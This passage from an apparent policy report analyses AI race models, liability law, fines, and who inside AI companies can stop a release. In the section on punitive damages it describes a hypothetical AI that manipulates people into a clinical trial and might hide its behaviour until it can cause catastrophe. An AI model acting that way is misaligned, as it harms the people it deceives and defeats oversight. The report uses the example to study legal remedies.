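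The 54% figure probably rests on too pessimistic a view of how companies would respond. The companies in Gan's model react to safer conditions by putting the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research, which leaves none for customers. They can do this because their payoff does not include customer revenue, which real companies need, partly to pay for the computing power. Gan also does not estimate how well the audits would work.

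### Whether fewer, larger firms race less

In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is lower with fewer competitors. Two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% probability of catastrophe. The probability rises to 75% with three companies and 81% with four or five. With a single company, the formula reduces to the discount rate, so a monopolist would choose the same pace as the common rule. These figures are based on the assumption that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each extra company adds its own danger, each may race less hard as the number grows, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

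Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Dziuda (2026) explains in *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* that the firms finish at random times. The chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at whichever firm finishes first. A catastrophe hurts every firm, but if there is none, the first to finish takes the prize. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed, and reaching AGI becomes more dangerous.

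When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win. The two rivals in *Strategic Preemption* reason similarly.

Whether larger firms are safer depends on how many there are. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. When there are few firms, they also put some of those resources into safety, which can lower the risk of catastrophe, but when there are many firms, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk after a wave of mergers, even if it would have reduced it before.

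*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result from the 2026 paper. In its model, the danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes everyone less reckless. Merging five firms into two would therefore make the race worse, and only merging them into one would end it. Polborn also co-wrote the 2026 paper, so the difference probably reflects the models' assumptions more than a dispute between schools of thought.

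The case for fewer firms is thus reasonable, but it depends on the details of the race. Even if all the American developers merged, they would still be racing against Chinese ones, and a true monopoly would bring back the concerns about concentrated power.

### Laboratory races

Researchers use games to study AI races because they can't rerun a real race under different rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe, which advanced them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

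Unsafe choices exposed the winner to a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of this setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People did not play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and a separate test of risk tolerance did not predict who played unsafely. The researchers had predicted both effects before collecting data.

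The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, the odds that this player would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title, that players who were behind tended to take more risks. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe. Because the researchers found these patterns only after the planned tests failed, another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

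The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, so the experiment did not test what people do when a disaster would hurt both sides. Its results do give a reason to doubt precise predictions about races. A theoretical model of the same game predicted about 98% unsafe play when the maximum risk was 60% and about 2% when it was 90%, but people behaved almost identically in the two groups.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports how seven language models played the two-player game, with 60 records of play for each. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Individual models also varied less from game to game than people did. In separate races with three to five players, unsafe play by two OpenAI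 models did not rise steadily with group size, though the payoffs also changed with group size.

These percentages are weak evidence of any model's general attitude to safety. Instructions to play a more risk-seeking executive raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. When Pham and colleagues tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models, so some of the apparent strategies may be mistakes.

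### When competition favours safety

Competition is less dangerous when winning depends more on skill than on haste. In *Racing to the precipice*, increasing the relative importance of skill (µ) reduces the risk regardless of what the teams know. Gan similarly finds that halving the importance of arriving early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Technology largely determines how much companies can gain by skipping precautions, but customers affect the value of a head start, which is smaller if they can easily switch to a better model six months later.

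Sharing the gains has a similar effect. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that the second rival gets almost nothing, while *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers. In the numerical example above, a 20% share for the second rival raises the threshold for deploying from 12.5 to about 21. Reaching the planner's 112.5 takes a share of about 44%. A contract that required the winner to share its profits would therefore have to be generous, and both sides would have to trust it.

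Competition can also make a developer wait longer to deploy if it can learn from its rivals' mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may hold back to let others experiment first, sometimes for longer than is best for the industry as a whole. Firms may instead deploy too early when being first brings large advantages, and this becomes more likely as their technologies grow more alike.

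A company's restraint helps more if its rivals also slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to do so when one firm makes a credible commitment to safety. Gan finds that the response depends on the number of companies and the size of the prize. With two companies, if one slows down slightly, the other always slows down too. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps whether it wins or loses. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Below those levels, the rivals speed up. Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which high risk rules out a perpetual race between two firms.

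If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Publishing a finished model's weights is much less open than this, because the developer keeps its lead until the release and can keep its research methods private. Full publication would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

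Safety might even help a developer win customers. Armstrong and colleagues, *Strategic Preemption* and Gan all leave out buyers who would pay more for a safer model or abandon a supplier after an accident. A bank or hospital has good reason to do both. But this pressure works only if buyers can tell which model is safer, and it is weak when most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

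## Why the developer bears only part of the harm

An externality is a cost of an action that falls on people other than the person who takes it. If a criminal uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if neither they nor the hospital bought anything from the developer. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will tend to deploy too early and spend too little on safety, even if it judges the risk correctly and has no rivals. Customers can correct part of this problem, and the law can make developers pay for some of the remaining harm.

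### When customers pay for safety

Customers push a developer towards safety when accidents cost them money. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The developer loses nothing directly, but agencies will pay more for a safer model.

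In the model, each agency's cost per unit of output is a + b/k^β, where k is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot, b measures how much accidents cost the agency, and β is how quickly extra data reduce that cost. The term a covers costs that no amount of safety training removes. If the agencies do the final safety training themselves, the most profitable amount of data is proportional to b^(1/(1 + β)). With β = 1, an agency that bears a tenth of the cost of its accidents uses about a third as much safety data as one that bears all of it. Market pressure to invest in safety training therefore weakens as more of the harm falls on outsiders.

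Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each tries to gain on the others by having fewer accidents. But the developer may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency at once while it negotiates fees with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit.

Making the developer liable does not always increase its investment in safety. If a regulator shifts some of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, the developer recovers the money through higher fees and invests the same amount in safety. Adding new liability raises investment if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the added liability mainly lowers profits, and investment may fall.

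Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors whose cost comes back to the company using the model.

### The judgment-proof problem

Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But a company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

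Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is deciding whether to deploy an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss is $10 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. If it expects a $2 billion profit, it gains at least $1 billion on average by going ahead. If that profit is the only benefit, society as a whole loses $8 billion on average.

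The same limit reduces spending on precautions. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, ℓ the loss it would cause and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)ℓ. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. If it is indifferent to risk and y is less than ℓ, it minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care, and none at all if its assets are small enough. In the example, a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $5 billion to society, but the company would pay no more than $500 million for it.

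Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the precaution costs $800 million and courts require it. The company would take it, because doing so removes its liability and avoids an expected loss of $1 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution would save the company only $500 million, so the company would not take it. But a negligence rule has this effect only if courts know which precautions to require. It also lets the company ignore the remaining 0.5% risk when deciding whether to deploy.

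Larger firms have more to lose. The company in the example would reject the deployment if it were worth more than $200 billion, and at $1 trillion it would take the full harm into account. This counts in favour of concentration, since a small developer could cause as much harm with less at stake. However, a large company can weaken its incentive to avoid harm by putting risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

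### Strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts applying American negligence law rarely consider whether a developer should have deployed a system at all. He compares this to a car accident, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a developer that completed the standard tests would probably escape liability, even if it knew that its safeguards were unlikely to hold.

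Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already imposes strict liability for such activities. A developer would then have to weigh the harm from a deployment even if no known precaution could prevent it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would write this rule into law. The bill would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. A developer that published open weights would remain liable for five years if the model caused a reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, even if the copy involved had been modified. Developers could not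 use contracts to make their customers cover the damages, although they could still raise prices, as in Tsoy's model.

One objection is that strict liability would slow useful innovation. Weil replies that it would do so only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want caution. This reply is weaker if the developer earns only a small part of the benefits. If a model helped cure a disease, most of the gain would go to patients, and a developer liable for all the harm might hold back a system worth deploying.

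Strict liability also does not solve the judgment-proof problem. The Future of Life Institute's summary includes no requirement to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, and the bill would exempt infrastructure providers. One of Shavell's remedies is instead to extend liability to others who have assets at stake and can control the company's conduct. A cloud provider that rents computers to a developer might qualify.

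### Punitive damages for near misses

The main problem Weil identifies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is that most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

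Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. Compensation would cover their injuries, and punitive damages the chance that a similar system would have hidden its behaviour until it could do far more harm.

The method depends on how often near misses happen. If there are 1,000 for every $1 trillion catastrophe, courts can cover the expected harm by charging $1 billion for each. If there are only ten, courts must charge $100 billion for each, which is everything the company in the earlier example owns. An AI system that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe might produce no near misses at all. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and Weil acknowledges that researchers still need to develop methods for this.

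Developers might also learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. A reply in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes this and suggests a partial remedy of setting damages highest for the kinds of accident whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

### Compulsory insurance

If the law required full insurance, a developer would pay for the risk in advance. At a fair price, insuring the deployment in the example would cost 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so a $2 billion profit would no longer tempt the company. Few companies would buy this much insurance voluntarily. Shavell points out that a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to bear.

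Whether insurance makes companies more careful depends on what insurers can observe. If they can check a developer's precautions and adjust the premium, the developer has good reason to take care. If they cannot, a fully insured developer pays the same premium whether or not it is careful and loses nothing in an accident. It may take less care than an uninsured company, which risks its own assets. To check precautions, insurers would have to rely partly on pre-deployment evaluations, which have limits.

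Weil proposes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. But the largest catastrophes would cause more harm than any plausible policy could cover, so Weil combines insurance with punitive damages. The United States capped nuclear operators' liability in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil considers a cap sensible only if the main aim is to compensate victims, because it gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

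A law could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may shut out some parties that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. In AI, a high minimum would favour the largest companies and increase concentration.

### A duty of care and other proposals in Congress

A duty of care requires a developer to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Courts usually examine whether a developer met this duty after an accident, but Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have discussed letting the US commerce secretary demand proof of compliance. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would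 override state AI laws. If officials enforced the duty before an accident, it would matter less whether the developer could pay for the damage.

"Reasonable" is hard to define for frontier models, however. Weil quotes a letter to California lawmakers in which Anthropic described AI safety as a young field whose best practices researchers are still working out. A developer could follow all of these practices and still deploy a dangerous model.

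Several other federal proposals would make lawsuits easier, including the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill. It would allow claims for negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). Companies that deploy someone else's system could face claims if they misused it or modified it without permission. They could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

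In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The bill would make developers and operators liable under both civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too few assets to be deterred by a lawsuit. But Hawley's call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

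Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act addresses externalities most directly. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and were preparing bills on company liability and other AI issues, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

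Courts have begun to consider similar claims under existing law. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that a court allowed a product-liability claim against a chatbot developer to proceed in *Garcia v. Character.AI*. But as of December 2025, no court had decided whether a developer was liable in the chatbot cases, according to the Drug and Device Law Blog.

### Fines compared with revenue

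A government can also fine a developer for breaking a safety rule even if no one has been hurt yet. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would set two maximum fines, $1 million and $10 million per violation per day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The AI Kill Switch Act, a later House bill, would allow fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. For comparison, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported from a securities filing. That is about $185 million a day.

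| Proposed fine | Maximum per day | Share of Anthropic's daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and assessment rules | $1 million | 0.5% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | $10 million | 5% |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $20 million | 11% |

A fine deters a company if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. A $10 million daily fine could make it unprofitable for a company to defy an emergency order covering a minor model, but the company might still profit from defying an order that covered its main product. Several violations at once would raise the total fine. Wilfully violating an emergency order would also be a crime, so the fine would not be the only deterrent.

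Fixed fines have less effect as companies grow. A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, $10 million was about two-thirds of its daily revenue. The same fines can be severe for smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act's tier for large developers begins at $50 million in revenue, for firms that also spend at least $1 billion on AI development. Fined $1 million a day, a firm near that threshold would owe about as much as its entire revenue after 50 days. A fine based on a percentage of revenue would avoid both problems.

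### Whether existing law is enough

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies are announcing plans to build products that would be illegally dangerous under existing law. Teachout thinks the companies want a special regulator and exemptions from existing law because these would be easier for them to control. Ordinary liability has made cars safer, and lawsuits over missing warnings have forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

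Teachout also expects investors to act as a check. Securities law requires a company that wants to sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks. Investors who read that a product might destroy civilisation should refuse to fund it, and the company should then abandon it. Teachout would also strengthen private lawsuits, whistleblower protections and enforcement by state attorneys general, and add safety laws. Spreading enforcement among many bodies would make it harder for the industry to capture them all.

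Pressure from investors is limited in the same way as the threat of a lawsuit. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so even a fully informed investor may accept a small chance of a trillion-dollar disaster in return for a large profit. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and their companies have continued to grow.

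Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their injuries because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside the developer's company. Some causes are too indirect for any court to act on. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes information about an advanced model, which helps competitors catch up and leads another developer to rush out a dangerous system. The victims could not realistically sue the first company, even though it had increased the risk. The stronger whistleblower laws that Teachout proposes would help with hidden evidence, but not with causes this indirect.

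Delay also makes lawsuits less effective. A lawsuit over an actual injury comes after deployment, and the court may take years to decide it. The company may deploy several more models in the meantime. The prospect of paying damages can still influence a company before it deploys a system, but less so if nobody knows how courts will rule.

Liability's most basic limit is that courts cannot repair some harms. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might leave the courts unable to function. Weil nonetheless rejects the view that tort law should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) argues that liability directly addresses the risks developers impose on others. But Weil accepts that if near misses prove rare, the government may need to approve AI systems before release, as it does with new drugs.

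## Who inside a company can stop a release

People who work at an AI company can act earlier than a court. They see the test results first, and the company's rules may allow someone to delay or cancel the release.

### The path of a release decision

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, set out the usual steps in its April 2025 version. Staff test a new model for dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides whether to deploy the model and accepts any risk that remains. The board can reverse that decision. Not every developer has a safety committee, but the other levels are much the same elsewhere:

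| Level | What it can do | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Report test results, recommend safeguards or a delay | The chief executive |
| Chief executive | Decide on deployment | The board, or a safety committee with a veto |
| Safety committee | Advise, or stop a release if it has a veto | Whoever appoints its members, by replacing them |
| Board | Reverse a decision, replace the chief executive | Whoever elects the directors, by replacing them |
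| Controlling shareholder | Elect and replace directors | Nobody in the company |

The people who know a model best can object to its release but cannot prevent it. Directors who can overrule the chief executive depend on executives for information, and they may hear about a release too late to stop it. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors could miss a model's internal use even more easily, because the company does not have to announce it.

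Replacing the chief executive is also a drastic way to stop one release. A director who thinks a model needs another month of testing may not want to start a leadership crisis over it.

### Who has the final say at five developers

| Developer | Who chooses the board | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
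| Anthropic | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders' share decides the other three | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Its parent company, Alphabet, has the board that matters | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who has most of the votes | The board, but Zuckerberg could replace the directors |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceX's shareholders, among whom Elon Musk has extra votes | SpaceX's board, with the same difficulty |

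Meta comes closest to control by one person. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, has more than half of the votes but owns less than 15% of the shares. This is a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Such structures are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

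Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held slightly more than half of the shareholder votes in 2025. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had ended without one. DeepMind's head can argue against a release, but Alphabet's management can overrule him.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

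Anthropic went public in November 2026 with control divided between two groups. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. However, members of the public cannot sue directors for failing to strike this balance, and shareholders can do so only if their stake is large enough.

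The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which has no financial value but lets the trust elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that filling one of those four seats requires an additional approval. The trust has seats for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company's success.

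In October 2026 the four sitting trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judges that the trust looks more suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Trustees can take advice, but they may find it hard to challenge executives on a technical question such as whether a safeguard will work.

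Accounts of the trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the registration statement states that the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The charter in force before the public offering required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer loops infers that the trust could then act through its directors. To stop a release, trustees would have to persuade those directors or replace them, and the directors would have to win a board vote.

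The trust can lose its board majority when a seat is vacant. Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and loops records that the trust had not filled the seat by early October. During those months its appointees held three of the six occupied seats, so they could not have outvoted the other three directors. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

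The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters and controls the other three board seats. The share belongs to a company whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that any four of them control the vote. If no majority agrees, the share's votes follow the split among ordinary shareholders. Issuing more stock does not dilute its voting power. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

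Neither group can easily abolish the other's rights by amending the charter. In a Delaware company, the board and then the shareholders must normally approve an amendment, and a class of shares generally gets its own vote on changes that would weaken its powers. The trust's share has no expiry date.

Stockholders could weaken the trust by changing the agreement that governs it, which is separate from the charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described terms that let a large enough majority of them do so without the trustees' consent. The online forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that such a provision might leave the trust with little power. In June 2026, investors could still end the trust and remove its directors by supermajority, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission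 Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026).

The public offering appears to have moved this power towards insiders. Ordinary shareholders now have 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot form a majority on their own in any vote that includes the founders' share. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees other than the founders have their own class of share, which votes only on limited matters. If this reading is right, the trust can restrain the company only when founders and employees disagree. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to gain control once enough founders have left.

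### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had more formal power than most. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the commercial company, and investors could not vote on its directors. On 17 November four of its six members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

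The directors had the legal right to fire the chief executive. They lost because the company's value lay mainly in employees who could leave, and investors supported the employees. Many of the staff also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Stead and Hobbs observe that staff can restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, but OpenAI's staff used that power to protect the chief executive from the board.

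The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a dangerous release. Gioino writes that the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. But according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The board also removed a popular chief executive with very little public explanation. Directors who published alarming test results and asked for a month's delay might have kept more support.

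In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director, and its Safety and Security Committee has veto rights over safety decisions. The veto is a useful change because the committee can block the release of a single model without dismissing anyone.

The committee's independence is less certain. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor whom Gioino interviewed, argues that the people now overseeing OpenAI are no more constrained than their predecessors. He says Altman selected the company's current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it. Directors with both roles would sometimes have to overrule a company they help run. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was an exception at the time of the restructuring, serving only on the Foundation's board. Fried also thinks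 OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who agreed to the restructuring to loosen its terms if those terms got in the way of selling shares to the public.

### Guardians who provoke a backlash

Fried and the doctoral researcher Idan Reiter warn that people appointed to protect a company's mission can end up damaging it. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission and who chose their own successors. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

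Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and prominent safety researchers later left. He considers Anthropic's trust more workable because investors' power to end it discourages trustees from going too far. Someone worried about catastrophic risk could draw the opposite conclusion, since trustees who fear removal may give way on the most important decision.

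Gioino counts only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind, too few to support much of a generalisation. Guardians may also succeed without public notice. Outsiders would hear about a boardroom crisis, but they might never learn that a trustee's private question had led a company to postpone a release.

### What safety frameworks require

A safety framework may require a company to strengthen security for a model's weights, or add safeguards against misuse, before deploying a model that could help novices make biological weapons. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that policies at Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI also address the risk of people losing control of an AI system. A written threshold strengthens a safety team's position, because an executive who wants to release a model without these protections must break or change a published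 rule.

However, several frameworks make precautions depend on what rivals do:

- OpenAI announced in April 2025 that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It attached conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.
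- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made the company's adoption of its protocols depend partly on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
- Meta's February 2025 framework based its most serious risk level on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already provides the same help, Meta's model may no longer count as the unique cause.
- Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Time reported that the company had dropped its promise not to release a model unless it could guarantee adequate precautions in advance. The new version promised a delay if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

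A reasonable argument for these clauses is that one company's refusal to offer a dangerous capability may prevent little harm if the capability is already freely available. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders who share control of Anthropic's Class F share, told Time that promises to act alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. But these clauses also let the least cautious developer influence everyone else's precautions. Even under OpenAI's conditions, its safeguards could fall until they were only slightly stronger than those of its least careful rival. OpenAI would also be judging its rival's safeguards with incomplete information, and it would have a commercial reason to find them inadequate.

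A developer can also change the framework. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and another senior officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust, whose trustees could not veto them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law makes a secret violation riskier, but a company can still openly rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient.

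Independent graders have given the frameworks low marks. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve of them in late 2025 against standards from other high-risk industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every point would have reached only 52%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' wider conduct as well as their written policies:

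| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |

No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent existential catastrophe in either edition. The institute campaigns for strict AI regulation, and another grader might weigh the same evidence differently, but SaferAI also gave low scores. Both sets of scores depend heavily on what companies publish, so a firm could score too low if its good practices are private, or too high if it ignores its own policy.

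### What employees can do

Employees can refuse to work on a release, resign or warn someone outside the company. The events of 2023 show how much power they have when nearly all of them act together. A few safety researchers who object to a popular product have much less, and if they resign, the company loses the people most likely to object next time.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an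 anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter.

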